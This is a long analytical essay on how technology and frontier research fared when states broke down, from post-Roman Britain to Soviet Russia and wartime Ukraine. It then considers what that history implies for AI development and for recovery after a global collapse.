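The eastern half of the Roman Empire, governed from Constantinople, still collected taxes in gold, and its builders lost little of their skill. In 537, when hardly anyone in Britain could build with mortar, they finished the church of Hagia Sophia, with a dome about 31 metres across. Techniques lost in Britain continued to flourish in the east, which is strong evidence that builders depended more on paying customers than on secret knowledge. After the east lost Syria and Egypt to Arab armies in the seventh century, building and coin use shrank there too. But scholars in Baghdad later translated many Greek works on medicine and mathematics, which preserved that knowledge under a different state.

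Western Europeans also made technological advances between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance. Irish monks built a tide-powered mill at Nendrum in about 619. By 1086, England had about 6,000 watermills, according to the Domesday Book survey. The Romans had used watermills too, so this was mostly the spread of an existing technology, but the upright windmills that appeared around the North Sea in the twelfth century were new. Farmers adopted heavy ploughs that could turn wet clay, padded collars that let horses pull harder, and a rotation that left a third of the land unplanted each year instead of half. Cropland in Europe more than doubled between 800 and 1300, according to estimates in *Recovery from multi-millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea*, a study of how human activity affected coastal waters.

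A village could have most of these things if it had a carpenter, a smith and enough food to support them. The main advances came centuries after the Western Roman Empire fell, when population and trade were growing again. They show that people can innovate without a large empire, but not that its collapse helped them.

### Competing states in China and Europe

Political division does not always bring economic collapse. During the Warring States period, from the fifth century BCE to 221 BCE, seven large kingdoms and several smaller ones fought for control of China. Each had officials, taxes and a large army. Metalworkers cast iron in reusable moulds, which let them make hoes and axes in bulk. Governments built irrigation works to feed more soldiers.

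According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, one of these projects began when the state of Han sent an engineer, Zheng Guo, to persuade its rival Qin to dig an enormous canal, hoping the work would exhaust Qin. Qin discovered the plot but let him finish. The canal watered so much new farmland that it made Qin richer. Qin went on to conquer Han and all the other rival states, which ended the rivalry that had encouraged the engineering.

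Rivalry between European states lasted much longer. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth became possible because no state ever rebuilt anything like the Roman Empire in Europe. Rulers who needed money for wars had to bargain with merchants, nobles and towns. People with unwelcome ideas could move, and an inventor or explorer turned away by one court could try another, as Columbus did when he went from Portugal to Spain. In China, by contrast, a single imperial government could end the whole country's great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century.

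The most obvious problem with Scheidel's theory is that more than 1,200 years passed between the last western emperor and the Industrial Revolution, so fragmentation can't have been enough by itself. India was also divided for much of its history, but it didn't industrialise first. China under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the country from 960, developed gunpowder weapons, movable type and a very large iron industry. Scheidel can reply that the Song faced powerful rivals to the north, but this makes the theory harder to test, since few empires have had no rivals.

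The historian Kenneth Pomeranz instead emphasises Britain's conveniently located coal and Europe's access to American land. Joel Mokyr agrees that political division helped, but argues that European scholars also needed a shared intellectual community in which they could read and criticise one another's work across borders. Rivalry can also lead to wars, which destroy workshops and kill the people who work in them.

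Scheidel's theory supports Hammond's premise that rivals can keep innovation going. However, the rivals Scheidel describes were working states that could tax, borrow and usually keep order at home, so his theory is little help in understanding a country where nobody can do those things.

### Which techniques survived

The table compares some of the better-documented cases.

| Technique | What it needed | What happened |
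|---|---|---|
| Linear B writing in Greece | A few trained scribes and a palace to employ them | Disappeared; Greeks wrote again after about 400 years |
| Wheel-made pottery in Greece | Local clay and nearby customers | Survived |
| Ironworking in the eastern Mediterranean | Common ore, charcoal and a smith | Spread |
| Mass-produced tableware in the Roman west | Safe transport and a very large market | Shrank for centuries; comparable again in perhaps the fourteenth |
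| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Local clay and enough customers for a specialist | Disappeared for almost 300 years |
| Fine jewellery in eastern England | Imported stones and a rich patron | Survived |

People generally kept techniques that were simple, local and widely known. They were more likely to lose those that depended on distant suppliers, large markets or a few specialists. This fits the view that frontier technology depends on the division of labour. Chip manufacturing would be especially vulnerable because it depends on all three.

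British pottery doesn't fit this rule well. The potter's wheel disappeared from Britain in the early fifth century, even though it is a simple device, clay is available almost everywhere, and people still needed pots. Ward-Perkins admits that this is hard to believe, and suggests that too few customers remained to support even one kind of specialist potter.

His explanation keeps part of the rule by redefining "simple". A potter's wheel is easy to build but takes long practice to use well, which is worthwhile only for someone who sells a lot of pots. A family that needs a few a year can shape them by hand. Greek potters kept using the wheel after their palaces fell, presumably because enough people nearby still bought from them. A tool's design is therefore a poor guide to whether it will survive a collapse, and the number of paying customers its users need is a better one.

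Fine jewellery-making, by contrast, survived. In the early seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo in East Anglia buried a ruler with superb gold ornaments, which local craftsmen had set with garnets from overseas. A king could protect a few goldsmiths from the poverty around them, much as a government might fund a protected enclave, but a goldsmith needed only a small workshop and an occasional delivery of stones. The king's wealth did not give him an industry that made good ordinary bottles. His grave also contained a plain wheel-made pottery bottle, probably imported, of a kind that a Roman peasant would have thought unremarkable.

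Written instructions were not enough to restore an industry. Medieval monks copied the work of the Roman architect Vitruvius, which explains how to use volcanic ash from near Naples to make concrete that sets under water. The recipe survived, but for centuries nobody in northern Europe had the ash, the ships or the money to build a Roman harbour.

When Britons recovered a lost technique, they often got it from neighbours. In 674 the abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church for his new monastery at Monkwearmouth, in north-east England, so he brought masons from Gaul. He later brought glassmakers, who taught their craft to the locals. He could find masons in Gaul because builders there had never entirely stopped working in stone. If they had, his monks would have had to work out the methods again from ruins and old books.

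## Research and industry in modern states that were breaking down

Ancient and medieval rulers rarely paid people to make discoveries, but twentieth-century governments and companies did so routinely. Several of those governments later ran out of money, persecuted their scientists or fell.

The best-known successes of research and industry in states that were breaking down suggest the hypothesis that frontier progress persists through a breakdown only where a surviving state or an outside patron funds and guards an enclave for it. Germany, China, Russia and Somalia broke down in very different ways, so together they test this hypothesis reasonably well. Ukraine since 2022 is a useful contrast because its state has kept working under attack.

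### Quantum mechanics and the German inflation

After Germany lost the First World War, its currency collapsed. A dollar cost about 60 marks in the autumn of 1920 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. Rebel soldiers briefly seized Berlin in 1920, and French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the main industrial region, in 1923. But courts, police and universities kept working, so this was an economic crisis rather than a state failure.

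German research was in trouble even before the worst of the inflation. In 1920 universities and institutes still had their 1913 budgets, although salaries and prices had risen, according to *The origins of the Notgemeinschaft*, a history by the DFG, Germany's main research funding body. Foreign scientists also shut Germans out of conferences and journals. The chemist Fritz Haber warned that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran some of the best institutes, would soon have to spend its endowment, and that its buildings would come to resemble the empty palaces of Venice.

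In October 1920 German universities, academies and research societies founded the Notgemeinschaft, or Emergency Association of German Science, to raise money together. The national government had promised 20 million marks, then worth about $340,000. By November 1923 the same sum was worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Fritz Haber had opposed making the association an endowed foundation, because the interest would never have covered its needs. It depended instead on the national budget, which parliament approved every year, as DFG's *The Reichstag and the Notgemeinschaft in the Founding Years of the 1920s* explains. Industry gave less than the association had hoped, and the association spent nearly all of that money on research fellowships.

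Foreign money was especially useful because it kept its value. The historian Paul Forman has described how one of the association's committees supported atomic physics with money from the American company General Electric. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for three young Germans, Werner Heisenberg, Friedrich Hund and Pascual Jordan, to work with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Physics Today's *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* suggests that they would never have left home before the war. Alexei Kojevnikov explains in an abstract for iCHSTM (2013), a congress of historians of science, that these fellowships temporarily replaced the junior university posts that inflation had ruined. Even Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli struggled to find permanent jobs, according to Physics Today's *Postdocs then and now* (2021).

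The mathematician John von Neumann avoided the inflation in a similar way. He studied in Zürich, where money was stable, and came to Göttingen in 1926 after David Hilbert and Richard Courant applied for a Rockefeller-funded grant, according to *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics. Annotated Translations* (2024). Göttingen's physicists had little money of their own, so Hilbert moved some of the mathematicians' resources into quantum research, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

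Quantum mechanics advanced the frontier of physics, but it came after the hyperinflation. Heisenberg published his breakthrough in 1925, well over a year after Germany introduced a stable currency. Erwin Schrödinger produced his version in Zürich a few months later, and Paul Dirac developed his in Cambridge. During the inflation, German physicists kept up the important and inexpensive work of teaching, arguing and training the people who would make the discovery.

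The Weimar physicists worked in the open, without guards. They survived the crisis by travelling and publishing quickly, which staff in a closed laboratory could not have done. The case therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about money but contradicts the part about enclaves.

Forman also argued, more controversially, that the crisis influenced the physics itself. He thought that defeat had turned educated Germans against strict cause and effect, and that physicists gave up the idea partly to suit the public mood. If he is right, a breakdown can change the direction of research as well as deprive it of resources. His critics answer that experiments had already exposed serious faults in the older theory of the atom. Physicists in Cambridge also accepted quantum mechanics, although Britain had won the war.

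### Dismissals and bombs in Nazi Germany

Germany lost its leading position in science under a strong government. On 7 April 1933 the Nazis passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. The universities dismissed more than 1,000 academics. Allied bombers later destroyed many laboratories. The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings.

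For *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) collected data on every physics, chemistry and mathematics department in Germany and Austria at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. The damage varied widely, even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians, almost 10 per cent of its chemists and none of its physicists. Waldinger compared each department's output with its earlier output, after removing changes that affected all departments in the same year. He then estimated how much of the remaining change was associated with dismissals and how much with bombing.

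| | Dismissals, 1933–1940 | Bombing, 1942–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of losing 10 per cent | Output fell by 0.21 standard deviations | Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | None by 1980 | By 1961 |
| Papers in top journals lost by 1980 | 9,576 (33.5 per cent) | 1,028 (5.7 per cent) |

A standard deviation here measures how much departments typically differ from one another. The published version, Waldinger (2016), reports almost the same effects. The totals cover slightly different periods because the dismissals began a decade before the heavy bombing, but this difference cannot explain a ninefold gap.

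The Nazis had dismissed unusually good scientists. Those who lost their posts made up 15 per cent of physicists, but their papers had received 64 per cent of the citations to physicists' work from before 1933. Losing one scientist from the top 5 per cent reduced a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. The dismissed scientists' own papers account for only about an eighth of the total loss. Much of the rest arose because departments without their best people appointed less able successors for decades.

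Bombed departments recovered because governments rebuilt them, and by 1970 they may have been slightly more productive than departments that were not bombed. Physical destruction would do more lasting harm today in fields that depend on rare equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. The study found that scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less, and their output stayed low.

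Outside the universities, the German army spent heavily on Wernher von Braun's rockets at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. British bombers hit the site in August 1943, and the government moved production into tunnels, where the SS forced concentration camp prisoners to build the rockets and thousands died. In June 1944 one of these rockets became the first man-made object to reach space. Researchers at this guarded site made major advances while German cities burned, but the German state was still collecting taxes, running railways and supplying the site. When the state fell in May 1945, the work in Germany stopped, and the United States and the Soviet Union took the engineers and continued it.

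### Protected projects in China's Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao Zedong encouraged students to attack teachers, officials and anyone else they suspected of disloyalty. Universities stopped admitting students. Courts in many places stopped working, and by 1967 rival factions were fighting in the streets, some with army weapons. The army held together, and enough of the central government kept working to pay for the projects it valued most.

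The hydrogen bomb was one of these projects. China exploded one on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The United States had taken more than seven years. Premier Zhou Enlai and Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran defence research, kept the factions away from the weapons scientists as well as they could and put key institutes under army control. China launched its first satellite in April 1970.

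Their protection was far from complete. In June 1968 a faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on rocket materials. Zhou responded by having officials draw up lists of experts for soldiers to guard. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had done much to start the satellite programme, killed himself that October. Other scientists spent years doing farm labour.

Other countries had already built both the bomb and the satellite, so neither was frontier progress. Chinese scientists had to solve most of the problems themselves, but they knew that solutions existed. A team that knows this can judge which projects are worth protecting much more easily than a team trying something nobody has done.

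China's secret military programme on malaria produced something new. Hanoi had asked China for help because malaria was disabling North Vietnamese soldiers and the parasite had become resistant to existing drugs. Chinese officials launched the programme on 23 May 1967 and called it Project 523 after the date. It eventually involved some 500 researchers at about 60 institutes.

Tu Youyou, a chemist in Beijing, joined China's military project to find malaria drugs in 1969 and searched old medical texts for remedies. Extracts of sweet wormwood worked in some tests and failed in others. A fourth-century text recommended soaking the plant in cold water and wringing out the juice, so she suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. She switched to ether as a solvent because it boils at a low temperature, and in October 1971 an extract cleared the parasites from infected mice. Because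 the Cultural Revolution had closed drug workshops, her team prepared larger amounts in household vats and tested the extract on themselves. The drug they isolated, artemisinin, has since saved millions of lives, and Tu shared a Nobel Prize in 2015.

A military order gave Tu Youyou a salary, colleagues and some safety from political attack. Factories had closed, but her equipment was simple enough that she could use vats instead. Physicists who needed a particle accelerator could not have improvised one.

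The loss from closing the universities was delayed, because the protected projects were using people who had trained at universities before 1966, many of them abroad. The universities began taking students again in 1970 but chose them largely by political background, and national entrance examinations returned only in 1977. For about a decade, China trained hardly any scientists in the usual way.

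### Russian science without a paymaster

The Soviet Union supported science on a huge scale, with about 97 per cent of the money coming from the central budget. That budget disappeared when the country dissolved in December 1991. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) traces what happened in Russia. The government still existed but collected too little tax, and ministers worried far more about striking miners and restless soldiers than about protesting physicists.

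| Year | Public spending on civilian science, share of GNP | Research staff, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03% | 86% |
| 1992 | 0.54% | 79% |
| 1995 | 0.36% | 55% |
| 1998 | 0.28% | 44% |
| 1999 | 0.32% | 45% |

Partly because Russia's economy was shrinking, federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold in real terms. Institute directors stopped buying equipment so they could pay salaries, and some rented out rooms. Staff figures understate the losses because many people kept their posts on paper while earning a living elsewhere.

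Emigration attracted the most attention abroad. FREE Policy Brief (2014) shows a large increase in Russian scientists moving to the United States in the early 1990s. Estimates of the total who left for all countries in 1993–1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000. However, Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who went abroad, ten left research for other work inside Russia. Most of the lost expertise was therefore still in the country, among people who now worked as traders or taxi drivers.

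Scientists who emigrated did not necessarily speed up science elsewhere. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that established American mathematicians produced less after Soviet mathematicians arrived. The newcomers' work made up for the decline, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased total output. A country can lose its best researchers without the rest of the world gaining as much, especially if universities abroad have a fixed number of jobs.

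Foreign donors kept part of Russian science going in the 1990s. Vladimir Fortov, who had run a Russian research foundation, estimated that foreigners paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995. The foreign share of all research funding rose by only about ten percentage points during the decade, so his estimate can be right only if donors heavily favoured basic research.

The financier George Soros began the best-studied programme in December 1992. It gave former Soviet scientists $500 each, about a year's salary, and Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, counts more than 28,000 recipients. Donors usually choose the most promising applicants, who would probably have done well anyway, so simply comparing recipients with rejected applicants would exaggerate the effect of the grants. Soros wanted to distribute the money quickly, so he instead used a crude rule that required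 three publications in approved journals since 1988.

The rule gave Ganguli a fair comparison. For example, of two physicists who each published two papers in 1992, only one might have qualified for the grant, because her earlier paper appeared in 1988 and her colleague's in 1987. The two were probably equally able, so any difference in their later careers is likely to come from the grant.

Many who qualified never applied, and the data contain some mistakes about who received money. Scientists just above the line were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just below it. They published about 0.4 more papers on average between 1994 and 1997. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives roughly 2.6 extra papers for each scientist whom the rule led to a grant. The full statistical estimates in Ganguli (2011), an earlier draft of the study, are more cautious:

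| Outcome | Just below the line | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Papers, 1994–2002 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | 40 percentage points |

Each extra paper cost Soros about $100. The grant kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where they had fewer other ways to earn money. In Moscow it made scientists less likely to emigrate, perhaps because leaving was easier from there and some needed only enough to live on for a year.

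These effects are surprisingly large for a single payment, and some doubt is reasonable. The calculation multiplies a small difference several times, so small errors become large ones. In a second comparison, which included scientists whether or not they applied, those who were eligible published about 20 per cent more a year than those just below the eligibility cutoff. Ganguli treats that figure as a lower bound. Both methods measure what $500 did for scientists with modest records, not for the leaders of a field. The grants helped people who already had training, colleagues and some equipment to carry on, but did not create working laboratories.

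Some Russians made frontier progress in the 1990s with foreign help. Physicists at Dubna, near Moscow, produced the first atoms of element 114 at the end of 1998, working with an American laboratory that supplied the plutonium. The rocket company Energomash developed the RD-180 engine for American Atlas rockets, which first flew with it in 2000. The American buyers funded the engine, as a patron might have.

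Russian research began to recover in 1999, when, for the first time since 1991, the government delivered the research money it had promised. The number of researchers stopped falling, but by then the country was short of scientists in their thirties.

### Somalia's telephone companies

Somalia's government fell in January 1991, and for many years no other government ruled the whole country. The state had failed completely, and most people had no working courts, police or tax system. *Better Off Stateless*, an early draft of a study by the economist Peter Leeson, cites an estimate that civil war and drought killed 300,000 people in the following year.

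Telephone companies flourished in Somalia. *Business without government* (Amble, 2004), citing a BBC story, reported that three companies were competing for landline and mobile customers by 2004, with some of the lowest prices in Africa. They paid no taxes and faced no regulator or state monopoly. According to *Reason*, Somalia had at least as many telephones per thousand people as its neighbours.

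*Anarchy and Invention*, a World Bank paper by Tatiana Nenova and Tim Harford, describes three methods that made this possible. Businesses used foreign institutions, for example by banking abroad. They dealt with people they trusted, often from the same clan. They also simplified transactions until they needed neither foreign institutions nor trust. For instance, electricity sellers charged by the light bulb, so they didn't need meters.

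Somali phone companies relied heavily on foreign help. Nenova and Harford report in *Anarchy and Invention* that many worked with large foreign firms, including Sprint in the United States and Telenor in Norway. These partners connected Somali callers to the rest of the world. The phone companies also used foreign equipment, and much of the money their customers spent on calls came from relatives abroad. Mobile money later became more common in Somalia than in most rich countries, but Kenyans had used it first.

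In *Better Off Stateless*, Leeson (2007) argues that a sufficiently predatory government can be worse than none. He compared Somali living standards before and after 1991 and found that most had improved. A serious weakness of this comparison is that phones, vaccines and aid were spreading in most poor countries during those years, so some of the improvement would probably have come under a government too. The earlier figures also cover years when Somalia's dictatorship was already fighting rebels.

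The argument over Leeson's figures hardly matters for frontier progress, since Somalis were adopting existing technology whether or not they were better off. Somalia had hardly any frontier research to lose in 1991, so the absence of Somali inventions does not prove that state failure prevents such research. The companies' success does support Hammond's claim that private firms can replace some public services, provided that other countries with functioning institutions supply equipment and bank accounts.

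### Innovation under attack in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 cut Ukraine's economic output by nearly 30 per cent in a year. Missiles have since destroyed much of the country's electricity generation, and millions of people have left. Even so, Ukrainian engineers have changed how armies fight. By 2024 they were making well over a million drones a year, many of them in small workshops that changed their designs every few weeks as Russian jamming improved.

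Some of Ukraine's wartime work has advanced the technological frontier. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but its uncrewed boats drove much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, one of these boats shot down a helicopter on 31 December 2024, which no sea drone had done before.

Ukraine still had a working state, though, which collected taxes, paid soldiers and ran railways. A government agency called Brave1 gave grants to inventors and put them in touch with army units that would test their products. Foreign governments paid for much of the civilian budget, including pensions and teachers' wages, so Ukraine could spend its own taxes on defence. The workshops also bought many of their motors, batteries and circuit boards from China.

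Ukrainian science as a whole suffered despite military innovation. The war brought engineers money and an urgent problem to work on, but other scientists lost time, laboratories and colleagues. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in late 2022 and found that nearly a fifth had left the country. Those who left tended to be the most active researchers.

### Whether frontier progress needed an enclave

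| Case | What had failed | Who still paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1923 | Currency, research budgets | The state, industry, American donors | Groundwork for frontier progress |
| Germany, 1933–1945 | Legal protection of minorities, then cities and industry | The state | Lasting decline in universities; frontier progress in rockets |
| China, 1966–1976 | Universities, courts, local order | The state and its army | Mostly catching up; one new drug |
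| Russia, 1992–1999 | Public finance | A weak state, foreign donors and customers | Steep decline, with some frontier progress |
| Somalia after 1991 | The whole national government | Private customers | Adoption only |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Power supply, security of cities | The state and its allies | Frontier progress in drones |

In every case of frontier progress, someone with reliable money was still funding the work. That supports the hypothesis, but only some of these cases were enclaves. Peenemünde and Project 523 were secret and under military control, while Weimar physicists depended on open contact. Ukraine's drone makers are safer scattered, because a single guarded factory would have been an easy target for Russian missiles.

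Guards mattered where people were attacking researchers. Chinese scientists needed soldiers because mobs could enter their institutes. Russian scientists in the 1990s were in much less physical danger, and a $500 payment helped them more than a guard would have.

The best examples of research that continued without the protection of a special project come from work that needed little money. Alexander Friedmann worked out in Petrograd in 1922 that the universe might be expanding, just after Russia had been through revolution, civil war and famine. Chen Jingrun completed the best result so far on Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a tiny room in Beijing during the Cultural Revolution. Grigori Perelman did most of his work on the Poincaré conjecture in St Petersburg during and after the crisis of the 1990s. All three still had some support, since they had modest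 salaries or savings, and Ganguli notes that American food aid may have saved Russian science in 1921–1923.

Yuan Longping's hybrid rice is a harder case, because it required years of field trials. He worked at an agricultural school in Hunan, outside the military programme, and in 1968 someone tore up his seedlings. He saved a few, and by 1973 his team had a hybrid that farmers could grow. The state supported him and later organised a large national effort, but for several years he had little protection beyond favourable letters from officials.

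These cases are consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis, that expensive frontier work continues only where a solvent government, donor or customer, possibly in another country, pays for it. No private company in these cases continued expensive frontier research on local earnings alone after the state around it had failed. Six cases are too few to show that this is impossible, and Somalia, the only one with complete state failure, had no company doing such research to begin with.

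### The projects that nobody remembers

The cases also give too favourable an impression, because historians write more about discoveries than about cancelled projects. For example, the discovery of artemisinin during the Cultural Revolution is better known than the crewed spacecraft project that Chinese engineers started at about the same time and had to abandon in 1972.

Russia has more striking failures. Its space shuttle, Buran, flew only once, without a crew, in 1988. The government cancelled the programme in 1993, and in 2002 a hangar roof collapsed and crushed the shuttle. At Protvino, south of Moscow, workers dug a 21-kilometre ring tunnel for a particle accelerator, but the money ran out before physicists could use it. Both projects had excellent staff and strong backing until shortly before they ended.

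A fair way to measure how often frontier progress survives a breakdown would be to list every advanced project under way when the breakdown began and count how many were still making progress five or ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this across countries. Waldinger and Ganguli come closest because they followed thousands of ordinary scientists as well as the famous ones, and both found that heavy losses were normal without outside help. We know from the successes that frontier progress can survive a breakdown, but not how often it does.

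### How a private AI developer compares

A leading AI developer resembles these enclaves in some ways. It employs a small number of unusually valuable specialists, works partly in secret, and makes products that matter to armies. Waldinger's results suggest that losing its best researchers would do lasting harm, because they also attract and choose new ones.

Frontier AI development costs far more than most of the research that survived. Soros's $500 grants to about 28,000 scientists came to some $14 million. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about that much on capital every ten minutes in 2026. A foreign foundation could keep thousands of mathematicians at work through a crisis, but no charity could pay for frontier training runs. Only a large government or a very rich company that the breakdown had spared could take over the funding.

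Some AI research is cheap. A researcher with a few chips can look for better algorithms in much the same conditions as Weimar theorists or post-Soviet mathematicians, and a small grant might be enough for her to continue. Training the largest models is expensive, more like building the accelerator at Protvino. If these precedents are a guide, a breakdown would stop the large training runs long before it stopped people from coming up with ideas about AI.

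Researchers could also leave. Heisenberg took a train to Copenhagen, and an AI researcher could just as easily fly abroad with a copy of her company's models if nobody stopped her, though she would have to leave the data centre behind. A collapse in one country would therefore be more likely to move frontier AI development elsewhere than to preserve it on the same site, provided another country had enough chips and would admit the researchers. The collapsing country's government might try to keep them from leaving, much as Western governments in the 1990s paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home because they feared where else the scientists might go.

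Private developers earn money, unlike most of these enclaves. Energomash is the most encouraging precedent, because it kept developing engines by selling them to customers in a healthier economy. An AI developer could sell access to its models abroad even more easily, since it has nothing to ship. But the company would need working communications and banks, and its foreign customers would need a reason to prefer it to a rival in a safer country.

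In a collapse caused by AI, the public could also blame the technology itself. Red Guards attacked Chinese scientists for their education and supposed politics, and people did not blame rocket engines for the Soviet collapse. An AI developer that people blamed for the breakdown would be an obvious target, and a politician who offered to guard it would have to justify doing so.

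## How long an interruption would last

If researchers could move to a country with enough chips, a collapse at home might delay their work by only a year or two. A worldwide industrial collapse would leave them nowhere to go, and the delay could last for centuries. Some writers think technology would eventually recover even then, so a collapse would delay advanced AI but not prevent it.

### Whether development would resume

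In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a bold version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture. If research and development do not "effectively cease", he suggests, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding can bring one technology forward, but he expects neglected ones to arrive too, because better instruments and wider knowledge will eventually make them achievable with very little effort. If he is right, a government that banned large training runs while the rest of science carried on would delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

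Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued, for example if every government enforced a permanent ban.

A collapse threatens the conjecture's condition, that development efforts do not effectively cease, more than the conjecture itself. If research stopped for 500 years and then resumed, the condition could still be met, because Bostrom sets no limit on how long a pause can last. He asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they would still doubt it over 10,000 years. The conjecture could therefore be true but useless to a government planning for the next thirty years.

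Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. He points out that every past collapse was local, so other advanced societies could continue where the failed ones stopped. During the recovery after Rome's fall, for example, British abbots hired masons from Gaul. This example is weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, because no unaffected society would remain to supply skilled workers. Bostrom also considers an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, but thinks it unlikely. It would require a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and that no civilisation ever learns to prevent.

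The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested in 2015 why people might keep developing a technology that many of them feared. Societies compete for wealth and military power, which favours those with powerful technology. If one society refuses or loses a technology, a rival that keeps it may conquer that society, outproduce it or frighten it into adopting the technology. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism.

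Japan fits the argument well. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted the gun trade, and during more than two centuries of peace under their rule, gunsmiths made far fewer weapons. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers hurried to buy modern guns and ships, and by 1905 the country had won a war against Russia.

Jedlička would object that this, too, is technological determinism. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, because people may have a lot of choice about a technology in one country over ten years but very little across the world over several centuries.

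A more serious difficulty is that there might be little or no competition. A single world government could keep a ban in place without worrying about rivals, and after a very severe collapse the survivors might live in scattered villages that rarely met. Competition also favours whatever is useful at the time. Rival militias in a ruined country would all gain more from rifles and horses than from research on chips. Dafoe's mechanism might therefore take generations to favour advanced computing again.

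### How long rebuilding might take

William MacAskill has estimated a chance of well over 95 per cent that civilisation would eventually return to today's level of technology, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and left 8 million alive. Very few researchers have studied this seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone.

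Rodriguez considered a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants lose industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering. She is confident they would take up farming again. People in several regions began farming independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so the development of farming cannot have depended on rare luck.

Rodriguez is less sure about industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrialising. Others think that Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that encouraged inventors. A single case can't show whether Britain was early or late. Rodriguez guesses that a farming society would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise. If the chance is the same every year, there is a 90 per cent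 probability that it would happen between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. In a more pessimistic version, the average is 90,000 years.

People rebuilding would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. They could take screws and vehicles from ruins, learn from old engines and read surviving books. With manure, crop rotation and fairly simple tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, who could then specialise. But earlier generations have already used up the coal and ores that were easiest to reach. On balance, Rodriguez thinks recovery would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Dividing roughly 10,000 years in the better case and 100,000 years in the worse case by those factors gives approximately her ranges of 100–3,700 years and 1,000–33,000 years.

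The low end of the better range looks too short after a catastrophe as deadly as the one MacAskill describes. World population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. At that rate, 8 million survivors would become about 58 million people after a century and 8 billion after about 350 years. Nobody knows how many people a modern chip industry needs, but a population of 58 million would also have to fill every other job.

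Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She gets this from the risk that a natural disaster would kill everyone first, which she estimates at 1 in 870,000 a year. The chance of surviving t years is then:

(1 − 1/870,000)^t

This is 99.99 per cent for 100 years and about 96 per cent for 33,000 years, close to her lower figure. But the calculation assumes that people will recover if nothing natural wipes them out. It leaves out wars between survivors and the chance that they would settle into a way of life that never led to industry. The percentages therefore rest on guesses and are much less certain than they look.

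Rodriguez calls the work an incomplete draft from 2019 and 2020 and warns that parts of it are probably wrong. She has since come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. In a companion piece on whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction, she calls her research a first step and not a decisive one. MacAskill advised her on the project, so his confidence and hers are not independent evidence.

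Most of the breakdowns that AI might cause would be far milder than a worldwide collapse of industry. After an economic crisis, the factories and engineers are still there, so developers mainly need funding to resume. If the state fails in one country, developers there can buy what they need abroad. Waits of thousands of years are plausible only if industry collapses worldwide and does not recover before the people who knew how to run it have died.

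### Having to face the same danger twice

Rebuilding lost technology could bring back its dangers. In December 2025, MacAskill described a future in which humanity develops superintelligence safely but then suffers a catastrophic setback, perhaps from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. The survivors' descendants would eventually build advanced AI again, and would again have to make sure it did what people wanted. He calls the added danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up a hill.

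Suppose that the first attempt carries a probability p of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. If people survive it, they face a probability q of a catastrophic setback. The second attempt is as dangerous as the first. A catastrophe on the second attempt therefore requires three things in a row: surviving the first (1 − p), suffering a setback (q) and then failing (p). The total risk is:

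p + (1 − p)qp

MacAskill takes p = 17 per cent from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a risk of about 1 in 6 from all causes this century, and assumes that q = 10 per cent. The added risk is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17 to 18.4 per cent.

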